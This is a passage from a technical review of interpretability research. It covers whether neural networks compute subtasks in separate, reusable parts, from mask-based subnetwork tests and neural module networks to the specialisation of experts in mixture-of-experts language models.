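In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) used masks to look for the weights that compute each step of a single task. In one of their tasks, a network sees four images, three of which show one shape inside another and touching it, and must pick the image that breaks this rule. The network could check "inside" and "touching" separately, or learn only what the combination looks like. Lepori and colleagues call a network structurally compositional if it computes the steps in separate subnetworks, so that removing one leaves the others largely intact.

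They first trained a network on the combined rule and then learned a mask for "inside" alone. They tested the mask and its inverse on puzzles where the odd image broke only the "inside" rule and on puzzles where it broke only the "touching" rule. In a compositional network, the mask should do better on the first kind and its inverse on the second. They applied this test to the image classifiers ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, and to BERT-Small, a language model. Each image task combined two of three rules, which concerned "inside", "touching" and the number of shapes. The language tasks involved agreement between a subject and its verb, or between a pronoun such as "herself" and the noun it refers to.

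In all 16 combinations of network, task and step, the weights selected by the masks performed significantly better on one kind of puzzle than on the other. Removing those weights produced a significant difference between the puzzles in only eight combinations. In ResNet50 networks trained on touching and number, for example, removal had a selective effect for the "touching" weights but not for the "number" weights.

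The control with untrained networks shows why the second comparison matters more. Masks in these networks could also perform one step and fail at the other, so they passed the first comparison, but they failed the second. Removing a mask's weights reduced untrained ResNet50 networks to guessing on every puzzle, and in untrained BERT-Small it often harmed the wrong step. Three of the results from trained networks, including the one for "number", did not differ significantly from those from untrained networks.

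Lepori and colleagues' choice of settings may have made the positive results look stronger. For each trained network and step, they searched for the mask settings whose removal effects looked most compositional on validation data, then reused those settings for the untrained networks. A fairer control would run a separate search for the untrained networks too.

Pretraining a language model on general text gave more consistent results and far smaller masks. For singular sentences, the verb masks had about 17,000 to 65,000 weights in pretrained networks, but at least 950,000 in networks trained only on the task. Pretraining on images brought no clear benefit.

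These results do not contradict the double-addition test, because Lepori and colleagues tested for specialisation by looking for different steps that occur once each. They also point out that Csordás and colleagues never searched SCAN networks for a general "repeat" function, so one may have gone unnoticed.

### Reuse in language models

Later studies often find more reuse, especially where tasks share inputs and outputs. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a transformer on ten string operations, such as copying a string, reversing it or repeating its last symbol. They learned masks over activations instead of weights. The subnetworks selected by the masks for repeating the last symbol, repeating the whole string and swapping its ends also copied strings well, and combining masks produced subnetworks that could do further operations. All ten operations use the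 same input and output positions, so the network did not have the routing problem of the two sums.

Addition in different formats is a harder case, because each format represents the numbers with different tokens. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models addition and subtraction problems written in digits ("44 + 22") and in words. For each format, they estimated how strongly each feed-forward neuron affected the answer and selected the top 1%.

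| Format | Median accuracy | Average IoU with the neurons for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An IoU of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons that matter for adding numbers written as digits also matter for adding numbers written as English words, compared with 1% by chance. Models with more overlap were more accurate in English (correlation 0.75). The models got most of the Italian problems wrong, so they may not have been adding at all, and the low overlap for Italian does not show that they have a second adder for it. A test of reuse needs examples on which the network performs the subtask correctly in both formats.

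Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, met this condition by identifying neurons only from problems that three Llama models had solved. They compared symbols, Python code and word problems, and found a small set of neurons that mattered in all three. When a model failed in one format but solved the same problem in another, they copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. However, they chose the neurons from the later layers, where the answer can already be read from the activations. The transfer may have carried over a finished answer, which would show that the formats share neurons for expressing the result, but not necessarily for computing it. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges a similar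 ambiguity in its own experiments, where both tasks end in a yes-or-no answer.

Overlap can also come from parts that every task needs. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that an average of 73% of a task's key components were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or examples. Unrelated tasks often used different attention heads, which makes general-purpose parts a less likely explanation for that overlap. In the models that Li and Subramani studied, the components found for two different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56 with one method, while those found by two methods for the same task had an IoU of only 0.23. At the level of single neurons, there was little overlap between different tasks or even between different examples of one task. With one of the methods, a median of only 3.9% of the neurons that mattered for an example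 were among those that recurred in at least half of the examples. Showing reuse therefore requires using the same method and size of unit throughout, and finding more overlap between two occurrences of a subtask than between unrelated subtasks.

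## Checking whether named modules do their named jobs

In a neural module network, each module is named for its job, so a tester can check its output directly. If a module called "find" receives the word "dogs", it should mark the dogs in the picture.

### From a question to a network

In the design by Andreas and colleagues, a standard grammar parser reduces the question to a short program, so "What color is the truck?" becomes color(truck). Fixed rules then turn the program into a network. The innermost word becomes a module that searches the picture and outputs a heatmap, a grid of numbers that should be high where the truck is. Intermediate steps become modules that shift a heatmap or combine two, and the outermost step becomes a module that produces the answer. One set of questions about photographs required 1,995 modules in 66,549 different arrangements.

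Later versions have a few general modules that receive the relevant word as an input. The find module marks the objects a word names, filter keeps those with a given property, relocate moves from a marked object to a related one (for example, from a dog to its tongue), and count returns a number. Every question that needs to find something uses the same find module, so the network cannot learn the operation twice in separate weights, as ordinary networks did with addition. But training usually relies only on the final answers, which do not force the find module to find anything.

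### Why a correct answer is not enough

Suppose a picture shows three dogs, two of them black, and the program is count(filter[black](find[dogs])). The network can reach the right answer in several ways:

| | Find marks | Filter keeps | Count returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules do their named jobs | 3 dogs | 2 black dogs | 2 |
| Find also does the filtering | 2 black dogs | 2 black dogs | 2 |
| Count does everything | Arbitrary objects | Arbitrary objects | 2, from the picture itself |

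Asking "How many dogs are there?" may not expose a find module that also filters. Language models compute a vector for each word from the whole sentence, so in a question about black dogs, the vector for "dogs" may also carry the information "black". The module can then look for black dogs in that question and all dogs in the other. The original design also let the network bypass its modules, because it combined their answer with a prediction from the question alone. That prediction could be "brown" for the colour of a bear, whatever the picture showed.

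Specifying the later steps by hand does not solve the problem. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes a driving system that detects red lights and pedestrians and stops for either. If it mistakes every pedestrian for a red light and vice versa, it still stops whenever it should. This is a reasoning shortcut, in which correct rules give correct answers from wrongly identified concepts. More data cannot reveal the swap, because a system with the swap and one without it make the same decision on every possible example.

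In other tasks, the right examples do reveal the mistake. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) describes a network that sees images of a 3 and a 2 and is told only that their sum is 5. If a network swaps 1 and 2, it still gets 1 + 2 right but gets 1 + 1 wrong. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. A tester can therefore look for a way to relabel a module's outputs that leaves every training answer unchanged. If one exists, correct training answers cannot show that the module uses the intended labels.

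### Scoring the intermediate outputs

Subramanian and colleagues call a network module-wise faithful if each module's output is what a person would expect from its name. To measure this, they annotated the correct output of every step. They also gave the visual and text networks the correct programs so that, as with oracle routing, a wrong choice of modules would not count against the modules.

Their visual network judged whether a sentence correctly described a pair of photographs. Vision software drew 36 boxes around possible objects in each photograph, and each module gave every box a probability. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should select. A module selected a box if it gave the box a probability above 0.5, and the selection counted as correct if the box's intersection over union with an expert's box was also above 0.5.

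Precision is the share of selected boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the experts' boxes that the module found. The faithfulness score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

If three of four selected boxes are correct and the module finds three of six annotated objects, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.5 and $F_1$ is 0.6. Subramanian and colleagues computed $F_1$ for each example and averaged the results. The highest possible average was 0.89, because the software sometimes proposed no suitable box.

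| Version of the network | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible count module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Count adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Count also handles overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with words isolated from context | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, with pretrained find and filter | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The flexible count module had access to the visual content of the boxes, so it could count objects that the earlier modules had missed. In one example, find gave most boxes meaningless probabilities, but count still returned the correct answer, three. A count module that only adds up probabilities cannot make up for such errors, so training has to improve the earlier modules. But this simpler module counts an object twice if two boxes overlap on it, and it counts 20 boxes with a probability of 5% each as one object.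 The third version of count learns to ignore overlapping and unlikely boxes, using fewer than 300 parameters.

Isolating words from their context prevented find from using information meant for other modules. In one picture, find[llamas] selected the llamas without context but selected none with it, apparently because the sentence also contained "eating" and no llama was eating. Subramanian and colleagues also pretrained find and filter directly on their named jobs, using another set of questions with labelled boxes.

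The improvement was uneven, so a single overall score can hide a module that rarely does its job. Between the first and last versions, the find module's score rose from 0.12 to 0.52, while relocate's fell from 0.27 to 0.21. In the last version, find scored 0.71 on dogs but only 0.05 on safety pins, which were rare in the data. The gap between versions also depends on how the scores are averaged. When Subramanian and colleagues averaged over every use of a module instead of over examples, the gap was much smaller, with the first version scoring 0.39 and the last 0.55.

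Their text network answered questions about passages, many of which required counting, sorting or arithmetic. Its modules spread a total probability of 1 over the words of the passage. For 215 questions, annotators marked the spans of text that each module should select, and the score for a module's output was

$$I = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_{j \in S_i} p_j,$$

where $S_i$ is the $i$-th correct span and $p_j$ the probability of word $j$. Lower is better. With one correct span, a module that gives it half the probability scores 0.69, and one that gives it 1% scores 4.6. With several spans, even a perfect module cannot reach zero, because the spans have to share the probability. Five equal shares give about 8.0. The scores are therefore only useful for comparing networks on the same questions.

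Training some modules on their expected outputs improved the text network's faithfulness score from 11.2 to 6.5 (lower is better) and slightly improved its answers. Removing the sorting and comparison modules worsened faithfulness from 6.5 to 8.4, because the find module then had to pick out the longest touchdown by itself instead of listing all touchdowns. In a network trained without correct programs, adding a module that could extract the answer directly from the passage improved the answers from 60.8 to 63.5 $F_1$ (out of 100) but worsened faithfulness from 6.9 to 9.5.

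A module can also produce the right output without later modules using it. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) describes a test for this in language models that write out an intermediate result, such as a grading rubric, before making a decision. The tester corrects a wrong rubric or alters a right one, then checks whether the decision changes as the grading rule requires. In a module network, one could delete a dog from the find module's output and check whether the final count falls by one. If it doesn't, the count module is probably getting its information elsewhere.

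### Testing new combinations

A recombination test checks whether trained modules still work in arrangements that never occurred in training. It needs no annotated intermediate outputs. If the `find` module has learned to locate only black dogs, for instance, it should fail when a new program combines it with a different filter.

In *Systematic Generalization*, Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) built a simple test of this kind from pictures of scattered letters and digits. Each question asks whether one symbol is left of, right of, above or below another. With 36 symbols, there are 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, each first symbol appears with only one second symbol during training, which leaves 144 questions for training and 4,896 for testing. The number of training examples stays at a million, so the difficulty comes from the lack of variety.

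They compared two ways of connecting three modules. In a tree, two modules each receive the picture and the name of one of the two symbols, and a third judges the relation from their outputs. In a chain, the first symbol's module passes its output to the second symbol's module, which passes its own to the relation module. The tree answered the new questions almost perfectly. The chain did barely better than chance, although it had little difficulty when training included every question. Two networks without such modules, FiLM and MAC, got 35% and 14% of the new questions wrong.

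In the chain, the second module always receives information about the first symbol, so it can learn to recognise particular pairs, whereas in the tree it has to process its symbol separately. Named modules may therefore fail to generalise just because the designer connected them in the wrong order.

Training did not reliably find the right connections. When Bahdanau and colleagues let the network choose between a tree and a chain, starting with a 10% probability for the tree, it usually settled on the chain. In the hardest version, its error rate was 32% with one type of module and 48% with another. When the tree started at 90%, the network kept it and the error rate was under 1%. In another experiment, they fixed the tree but let each module learn which word to attend to. The average error rate was 27% when each first symbol was paired with only one other symbol in training, but 3% when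 it was paired with two. A little more variety in the training data can thus greatly reduce the need for a built-in constraint.

Results were less favourable on harder questions. In *CLOSURE*, Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019) trained networks on questions about computer-generated scenes of blocks, balls and cylinders. The training questions used phrases such as "the same size as the brown cube" only in certain contexts, and the test questions used them in new ones. The table shows accuracy in per cent for two module designs, both given the correct programs.

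| New use of "the same … as" | Modules exchange grids | Modules exchange single vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a description of position | 79.3 | 98.7 |
| In a comparison of two objects | 90.7 | 98.5 |
| After "or" | 44.8 | 91.5 |
| After "and", with a position | 64.9 | 86.3 |

The first design resembles one that had passed the simpler test with symbols. Bahdanau and colleagues could not explain why the results differed, but they suspected that grids let one module pass too much detail to the next, so that modules adapt to their usual neighbours. Further experiments suggested that compressing each output to a single vector was important. But Berlot-Attwell (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic VQA*, points out that the second design also shares weights among all modules and gives each one the picture, so output size may not be the only cause.

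Without the correct programs, the second design's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 64.9% on "or" and from 86.3% to 32.5% on "and". Most of the added errors came from the part that writes the programs, so a test without correct programs would have wrongly attributed them to good modules. Supplying programs also complicates comparisons between modular and ordinary networks. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) found that module networks generalised better on the symbol task, but cautions that the comparison is not direct because only the module networks received an ideal layout.

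Modules can pass a recombination test without doing their named jobs. When Subramanian and colleagues tested three of their visual networks on longer programs and new combinations of modules, the network whose modules were least faithful to their named jobs tended to do best. In their text network, which they trained on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested on minimums and "less than", faithfulness and generalisation improved together. Training some modules on their expected outputs raised the answer score from 32.3 to 78.3.

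A network can also score well on new combinations because their structure is familiar. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, examined ordinary networks that learn a small artificial language from 14 examples. A transformer answered 95.2% of new questions correctly, but 178 of the 200 test languages combined new symbols with a set of rule forms that had occurred together in training. Accuracy fell from 98.4% to 64.5% as questions grew from two to eight symbols, even though training had covered those lengths. The transformer also failed at some two-step problems whose steps it could solve separately. A recombination test for modules should therefore vary the length and structure of the programs as well as the words in them.

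### When a linear module specialises

Jarvis and colleagues use a simplified mathematical model to explain why modules often fail to separate. One example has eight objects, one for each combination of two sizes, two shapes and two colours. The network receives the three features, each coded as −1 or 1, and eight identity inputs, with only the current object's input on. It has to output the object's identity and some of its features. The network can get the colour from the colour input, the identity inputs or a mixture of the two.

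They define systematic generalisation as finding a part of the task with lower rank than the whole and learning it separately. Rank, the number of linearly independent examples that determine a mapping, is 3 for the features and 8 for the whole task. Three random objects are enough to determine the feature mapping unless two of them are opposites, such as a large red square and a small blue circle. The probability of avoiding opposites is $\frac{6}{7} \times \frac{4}{6} = 57\%$. Four objects are enough 91% of the time, and five are always enough. A network that learns the features separately can therefore handle objects it has never seen, but one that relies on identities has to see all eight.

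Jarvis and colleagues then work out which solution training finds. They study linear networks with one hidden layer, $\hat y = W^2 W^1 x$, whose weights start out small and random. Such a network learns a set of modes, each linking a pattern of inputs to a pattern of outputs. The strength of mode $\alpha$ after training time $t$ is

$$s_\alpha(t) = \frac{m_\alpha}{1 + \left(\frac{m_\alpha}{s_0} - 1\right)e^{-2\lambda_\alpha t/\tau}}, \qquad m_\alpha = \frac{\lambda_\alpha}{\delta_\alpha}.$$

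Here $\lambda_\alpha$ measures how strongly the input and output patterns vary together, $\delta_\alpha$ measures how much the input pattern varies, $s_0$ is the initial strength and $\tau$ sets the time scale. The strength starts near zero, then rises and levels off at $m_\alpha$. Modes with a larger $\lambda_\alpha$ rise sooner.

An object's identity determines its features, so the two kinds of input are correlated, and the mode that grows first mixes them. If there are $n$ features and the active identity input has strength $r$, their formulas imply that identities make up a share of

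$$\frac{r^2}{r^2 + 2^n}$$

of the squared weights in this mode's input pattern. With three features and $r = 2$, the share is $4/12$, or one third. Part of the answer about an object's colour then depends on recognising that particular object, which the network cannot do if the object is new. Jarvis and colleagues prove that an undivided network of this type never learns a fully systematic mapping on any data set in the family they study.

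Giving the feature outputs and the identity outputs separate modules helps only partly. Each module still receives both kinds of input, so identities still affect the feature outputs. The feature module becomes fully systematic only if it receives no identity inputs and produces no identity outputs. For example, in a picture task, a module meant to detect red could learn to rely on the Ferrari logo if many of the red things in its training pictures were Ferraris.

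They also trained nonlinear networks on images of three handwritten digits side by side. The networks had to name each digit in one output and the whole number, from 0 to 999, in another. In an undivided network, learning to name the digits was tied to learning the whole numbers, and neither skill transferred well to new images. When each output had its own set of layers, the network named digits in new images almost perfectly.

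This supports the claim that a shared hidden layer can prevent specialisation, but it does not test the stricter condition about inputs, because both sets of layers received the whole image. The digit layers generalised well anyway. The vector-exchanging modules in *CLOSURE* also received the whole picture and still recombined better than modules that did not. In practice, a module may therefore specialise without perfectly separated inputs. The theory also depends on small initial weights. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) uses linear networks to study how the initial weights affect specialisation, though it defines specialisation differently.

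A more recent nonlinear experiment fits the theory better. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, networks learned a bell-shaped function of two inputs from only some combinations of input values. A modular network generalised to the missing combinations, while a fully connected network and one with a narrow middle layer made sizeable errors. The modules had learned quadratic functions, but with arbitrary scales and offsets. They would have looked wrong if compared directly with $x^2$, so a tester should first check whether a simple rescaling makes a module's output match the expected one.

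### Named experts and written programs

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) built language models with four experts per layer, named language, logic, social and world after networks in the human brain. They began with 3,055 examples in which another language model had assigned each sentence to an expert. They trained each expert on its assigned sentences, then trained a router to choose between the experts. Finally, they trained the whole model on 939,000 examples without such labels.

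The experts' names partly match what they do. Removing the logic expert greatly reduced accuracy on two mathematics tests, while removing the social expert slightly improved it. Removing the language expert harmed performance on every test, as expected if the other experts depend on its output. AlKhamissi and colleagues also adapted tests that neuroscientists use to locate functions in the brain. Units that responded selectively to demanding problems were mostly in the logic expert. Units selective for language were mostly in the language expert in early layers, but in the world expert in later ones. The test for reasoning about other people's thoughts did not clearly identify the social expert, perhaps because it used only ten pairs of texts.

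These results show which kinds of text an expert matters for, which is weaker than showing module-wise faithfulness. An annotator can draw the correct output for "find the dogs", but "social" does not specify an operation, so there is no correct output to compare with the expert's.

Other recent systems keep precise operations but no longer train all the modules together. In VisProg, a language model writes a program that calls existing vision models. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) reports a manual check of 100 examples from each of three data sets, including the one Subramanian and colleagues used for their visual network. Most errors came from the vision models and very few from the programs. One question asked whether a picture showed a plastic laptop or a plastic chair. The program was right, but a vision model wrongly classified the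 laptop as not plastic. The mistake was easy to locate because the output of that step was readable.

*Vis2State* (2026) has a language model inspect a visual puzzle, write down its state and run code on that state. Perception errors were the largest group on three of four benchmarks, at 44% to 55% of all errors. On the fourth, 44% of errors came from misrepresenting the puzzle or inferring the wrong rule. When code computes the answer from the written state, it cannot use the picture to make up for a mistake, whereas the flexible count module could.

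## Testing the experts of mixture-of-experts language models

In most mixture-of-experts models, the experts have no assigned jobs, so a tester has no expected output to compare theirs with. A tester can still find out which tokens the router sends to an expert and what the model can no longer do when that expert is removed. Routing alone doesn't show what the model needs an expert for, since a router might send all medical text to one expert even though the model answers medical questions just as well without it.

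### The router and the load-balancing loss

In each layer, the router computes a score $r_i$ for every expert from the current activation $x$. It then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}.$$

Only the $k$ experts with the highest $p_i$ process the token. If $K$ is the set of these experts, the layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in K} p_i\, E_i(x) + \sum_j E^{\text{shared}}_j(x).$$

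Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $p_i$ is its routing weight. The second sum covers the shared experts, which some models lack. If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, their routing weights are 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. With $k = 2$, the layer adds 0.61 times the first expert's output to 0.22 times the second's. Some models rescale the chosen weights so that they add up to 1.

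To prevent collapse, designers usually add a load-balancing term to the loss:

$$L_{\text{LB}} = n \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i,$$

where $n$ is the number of routed experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average of its $p_i$ over all tokens. Suppose there are four experts and each token goes to one of them. If every expert gets a quarter of the tokens and has an average $p_i$ of a quarter, the term equals $4 \times 4 \times \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{4} = 1$. If one expert has 70% on both measures and the others have 10% each, the term is $4 \times (0.49 + 0.03) = 2.08$.

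This term evens out the experts' workloads but doesn't specify which tokens each expert should receive. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that computing it over only a few documents can hinder specialisation by subject. The same problem arises with EMO's document pools.

### Four accounts of what experts specialise in

Four papers from 2026 reach different conclusions about how experts divide their work. In January, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, tested whether models use different experts for different subjects. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, into nine domains. They ran the questions through OLMoE-1B-7B (8 of 64 experts active), DeepSeek-V2-Lite (6 of 64 active, plus 2 shared) and Qwen3-30B-A3B (8 of 128 active). They recorded the routing weights at the last token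 of each question and averaged them within each domain.

The leading experts were nearly the same in every domain. The average intersection over union (IoU) between two domains was about 0.87 in all three models. In a model with eight active experts, this means two domains share about 7.4 of their top eight. Wang, Xu and colleagues call the experts that rank consistently high across domains a "standing committee". In the layers they describe in detail, a committee of two to five experts received between 30% and 70% of the total routing weight. However, its membership depended on how many experts the model used per token. When the researchers made OLMoE use six experts per token instead of eight, only 39% of the original members remained, and with four experts, only 17% remained.

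Recording only the last token may exaggerate the overlap. Test questions often end in the same way, such as with "Answer:", so the last token can be identical even when the questions are about unrelated subjects. In *MoEXViz*, Raman, Bajamal and Rawassizadeh (2026) counted all the tokens in their prompts and got a very different result for the last layer of OLMoE. Only two of the eight most used experts were the same for biomedical and legal prompts, an IoU of 0.14. They used only five prompts per domain, so this is just an example, but it shows how much the choice of tokens may matter.

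In April 2026, Herbst, Wermter and Lee concluded in *The Expert Strikes Back* that experts specialize in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. They tested experts from 14 layers of three models, including OLMoE. To find the passages in which each expert had the most effect, they ranked passages by the routing weight times the size of the expert's output, since the routing weight alone does not show how much an expert contributes. A language model read the top 20 passages for each expert, along with the words the expert promoted most, and wrote a one-sentence label. A second language model then used the label to distinguish 10 passages in which the expert was active from 10 in which other experts were active. Most labels had an $F_1$ score above 0.8.

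To check the labels further, Herbst and colleagues wrote new sentences for 30 of OLMoE's experts. For example, one expert should respond to "the" in "the elephant in the room" and promote "room". In most cases, the expert was among the top eight in its layer by direct contribution to the expected word. The router did not select the expert in 80% of cases on sentences written for other experts. These results are evidence of what an expert adds to the prediction, but the researchers did not remove any experts to see whether the prediction changed.

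Lasy and colleagues concluded in October that each expert handles many unrelated small topics. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that represent an activation using a few of many thousands of features. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. For every expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would select it, had a language model describe each feature, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features should all fall into one group if it has a single subject, but on average they fell into 10.8 groups in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. One expert responded to both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs".

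Twenty features spread at random over 50 groups of equal size would occupy about 16.6 groups, so the experts' features are more closely related than random features would be. But the difference may be smaller than this comparison suggests, because random features occupy fewer groups when the groups differ in size. The method also takes 20 features for every expert, however narrow its function, which makes it more likely to find variety.

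The November paper looks inside the experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, gave each neuron a score for each kind of text:

$$I_i = \lVert w_i \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t \big(p(t)\,a_i(t)\big)^2}.$$

Here $a_i(t)$ is the neuron's activation at token $t$, $p(t)$ is the routing weight of its expert (zero if the router did not select it), and $\lVert w_i \rVert$ is the size of the neuron's outgoing weights. They tested six models on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, and selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%. The overlap expected by chance is about 6%.

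The neurons selected for only one kind of text were concentrated in certain experts, with 13% to 23% of a layer's experts holding 66% to 83% of them on average. Those experts also contained neurons selected for other kinds of text, and the particular neurons selected within an expert from two samples of the same text overlapped far more than chance would predict. For the same subject, multiple-choice questions and free text shared only about 35% of their top neurons, averaged over several selection sizes, so some apparent specialisation by subject may be due to the format of the text.

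All four papers studied a version of OLMoE, so differences between models explain little of the disagreement. A larger part comes from what they measured:

| Study | What it measured | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | The leading experts at the last token of a question | Much the same experts serve every domain |
| Herbst and colleagues | The passages in which an expert has the most effect | Each expert has a narrow task |
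| Lasy and colleagues | The features that predict whether the router selects an expert | Each expert serves many unrelated topics |
| Zhou and colleagues | The contributions of single neurons | Neurons specialise, and experts contain a mixture |

One expert could fit all four descriptions. It could be among the leading experts in every domain, have its strongest effects on LaTeX brackets, also receive text about herbs, and use different neurons for each.

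The April and October papers reach different conclusions about whether one short description can capture an expert. When Lasy and colleagues applied the April method in their test, its descriptions scored 0.31 on OLMoE and 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.60 and 0.49 for their own method. These scores are not comparable with the 0.8 in April. Half of the passages in the April test were positive examples, so answering "active" every time would score an $F_1$ of 0.67. In the October test, 15% were positive, and the same strategy would score 0.26. The October test also required a closer match between description and passage. It sampled more broadly from the text that reaches an expert, while the April test used only passages in which the expert was unusually active. The October result is therefore better evidence about everything an expert does, and the April result about its strongest effects.

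### Whether routing predicts what the model needs

Engineers who want a smaller model often delete the experts that the router uses least. This assumes that routing statistics indicate how much the model depends on an expert. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested this assumption on OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B. They used four statistics, including how often the router selects an expert and its average routing weight when selected. At each of 200 positions in a text, they replaced the output of the highest-ranked active expert with zero and recorded the increase in loss, then did the same for the lowest-ranked active expert.

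They repeated this for every statistic in five layers of each model. Removing the highest-ranked expert did not reliably do more damage in any of the 60 combinations. The routing weight at the token itself predicted the damage only in the last layer of OLMoE, and only weakly.

One reason is that most single experts matter very little at any one position. Engmann and colleagues removed seven of the eight active experts in OLMoE, one layer at a time. In the early and middle layers that they tested, this raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average. An increase of 0.083 is like multiplying the probability of the correct token by 0.92. In the last layer, the loss rose by 0.431, which corresponds to a factor of 0.65. They did not test removing experts from every layer at once, which a model might not tolerate.

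Wang, Xu and colleagues found much more damage when they blocked the standing committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The share of MMLU questions answered correctly fell from 39% to 12% with the committee blocked in an early layer, 9% in a middle layer and 3% in a late one. In each case, the model gave no answer to more than a third of the questions. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that had lost only its knowledge of the subject matter would still get about a quarter of its answers right by chance. With the late committee blocked, only about 5% of the model's answers were correct. The committee may therefore matter more for producing an answer in the right form than for supplying the knowledge behind it. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not block random experts for comparison.

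A test on a larger model, however, suggests that heavy use in every domain does not make experts indispensable. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria blocked up to 32 of the most widely shared of the 128 experts in Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell gradually and by only about 11 percentage points.

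Zhou and colleagues tested the neurons they had chosen for each subject by deleting them. Removing the top 10% of neurons for code reduced accuracy on two programming tests to 0.4% or less in all six models, and removing those for mathematics had a similar effect on school mathematics problems. Removing a random 10% lowered scores by at most 16 points. The chosen neurons are clearly necessary for their subject, but Zhou and colleagues scored each deletion only on tasks from that subject, so the deletions could have damaged performance on other subjects too.

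One of their results also shows that accuracy can mislead. Removing the medical neurons from Qwen1.5-MoE raised its accuracy on a medical test from 14.6% to as much as 46.4%. The intact model had answered "maybe" to 472 of 500 questions, while the model without those neurons mostly answered "yes" or "no".

### Training experts to work in groups

If ordinary training does not give each subject its own experts, a designer can change the training, most directly by assigning the subjects by hand. FlexOlmo and BTX (Branch-Train-MiX) divide the training data into domains such as mathematics and code, train separate experts on them, and merge the experts into one model. Wang, Bhagia and Min object that this requires labeling all the training data by subject and fixes the list of subjects in advance. They also argue that it limits overall performance, although they do not compare their own model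 with either design.

Their model, EMO, needs no labels, because it only requires the tokens of each document to share a pool of experts. During training, routing works as follows:

1. The router computes $p_i$ for every expert and every token in the document.
2. It averages these values over the document and puts the $d$ experts with the highest averages in the pool.
3. For each token, it sets $p_i$ to zero for experts outside the pool and rescales the rest to add up to 1.
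4. The token goes to the $k$ experts in the pool with the highest values.

If $d$ equals $k$, every token in the document uses the same experts. If the pool contains all the experts, the model is an ordinary mixture of experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min draw a new pool size $d$ at random for each document, because a model trained with a fixed pool size worked well only at that size. In a preliminary experiment, a model that always trained with pools of 32 scored 36.6% on MMLU with 32 experts, but 33.6% with all of them and 29.6% with eight. A model trained with random pool sizes scored 37.0% with 32 experts, 38.1% with all of them and 33.7% with eight.

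Each processor usually computes the load-balancing term from only the few documents it is handling, which conflicts with these pools. If a processor has two documents, each with a pool of 32 out of 128 experts, at least 64 experts receive no tokens, whatever the router does. Wang, Bhagia and Min therefore added up the token counts from all processors before computing the term, which made training more stable.

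EMO has 14 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for any token. Each layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert, with eight active at a time. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained it on 1 trillion tokens, followed by a final phase of 50 billion, and trained a standard model with the same architecture on the same data. With all experts available, the two models performed similarly:

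| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests (average) | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five question-answering tests (average) | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Wang, Bhagia and Min describe this as matching the standard model. But EMO scored lower on every row except MMLU. The same was true of smaller runs on 130 billion tokens, where EMO scored 4.2 on GSM8K and the standard model scored 5.2. The pattern suggests a small but real drop in performance, most visible in mathematics and question answering.

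The pools also changed which tokens were routed similarly. When Wang, Bhagia and Min grouped tokens by their routing, the standard model's groups were mostly grammatical, such as prepositions or definite articles, while EMO's were based on subjects, such as health, US politics, or film and music reviews.

### Keeping only a few experts

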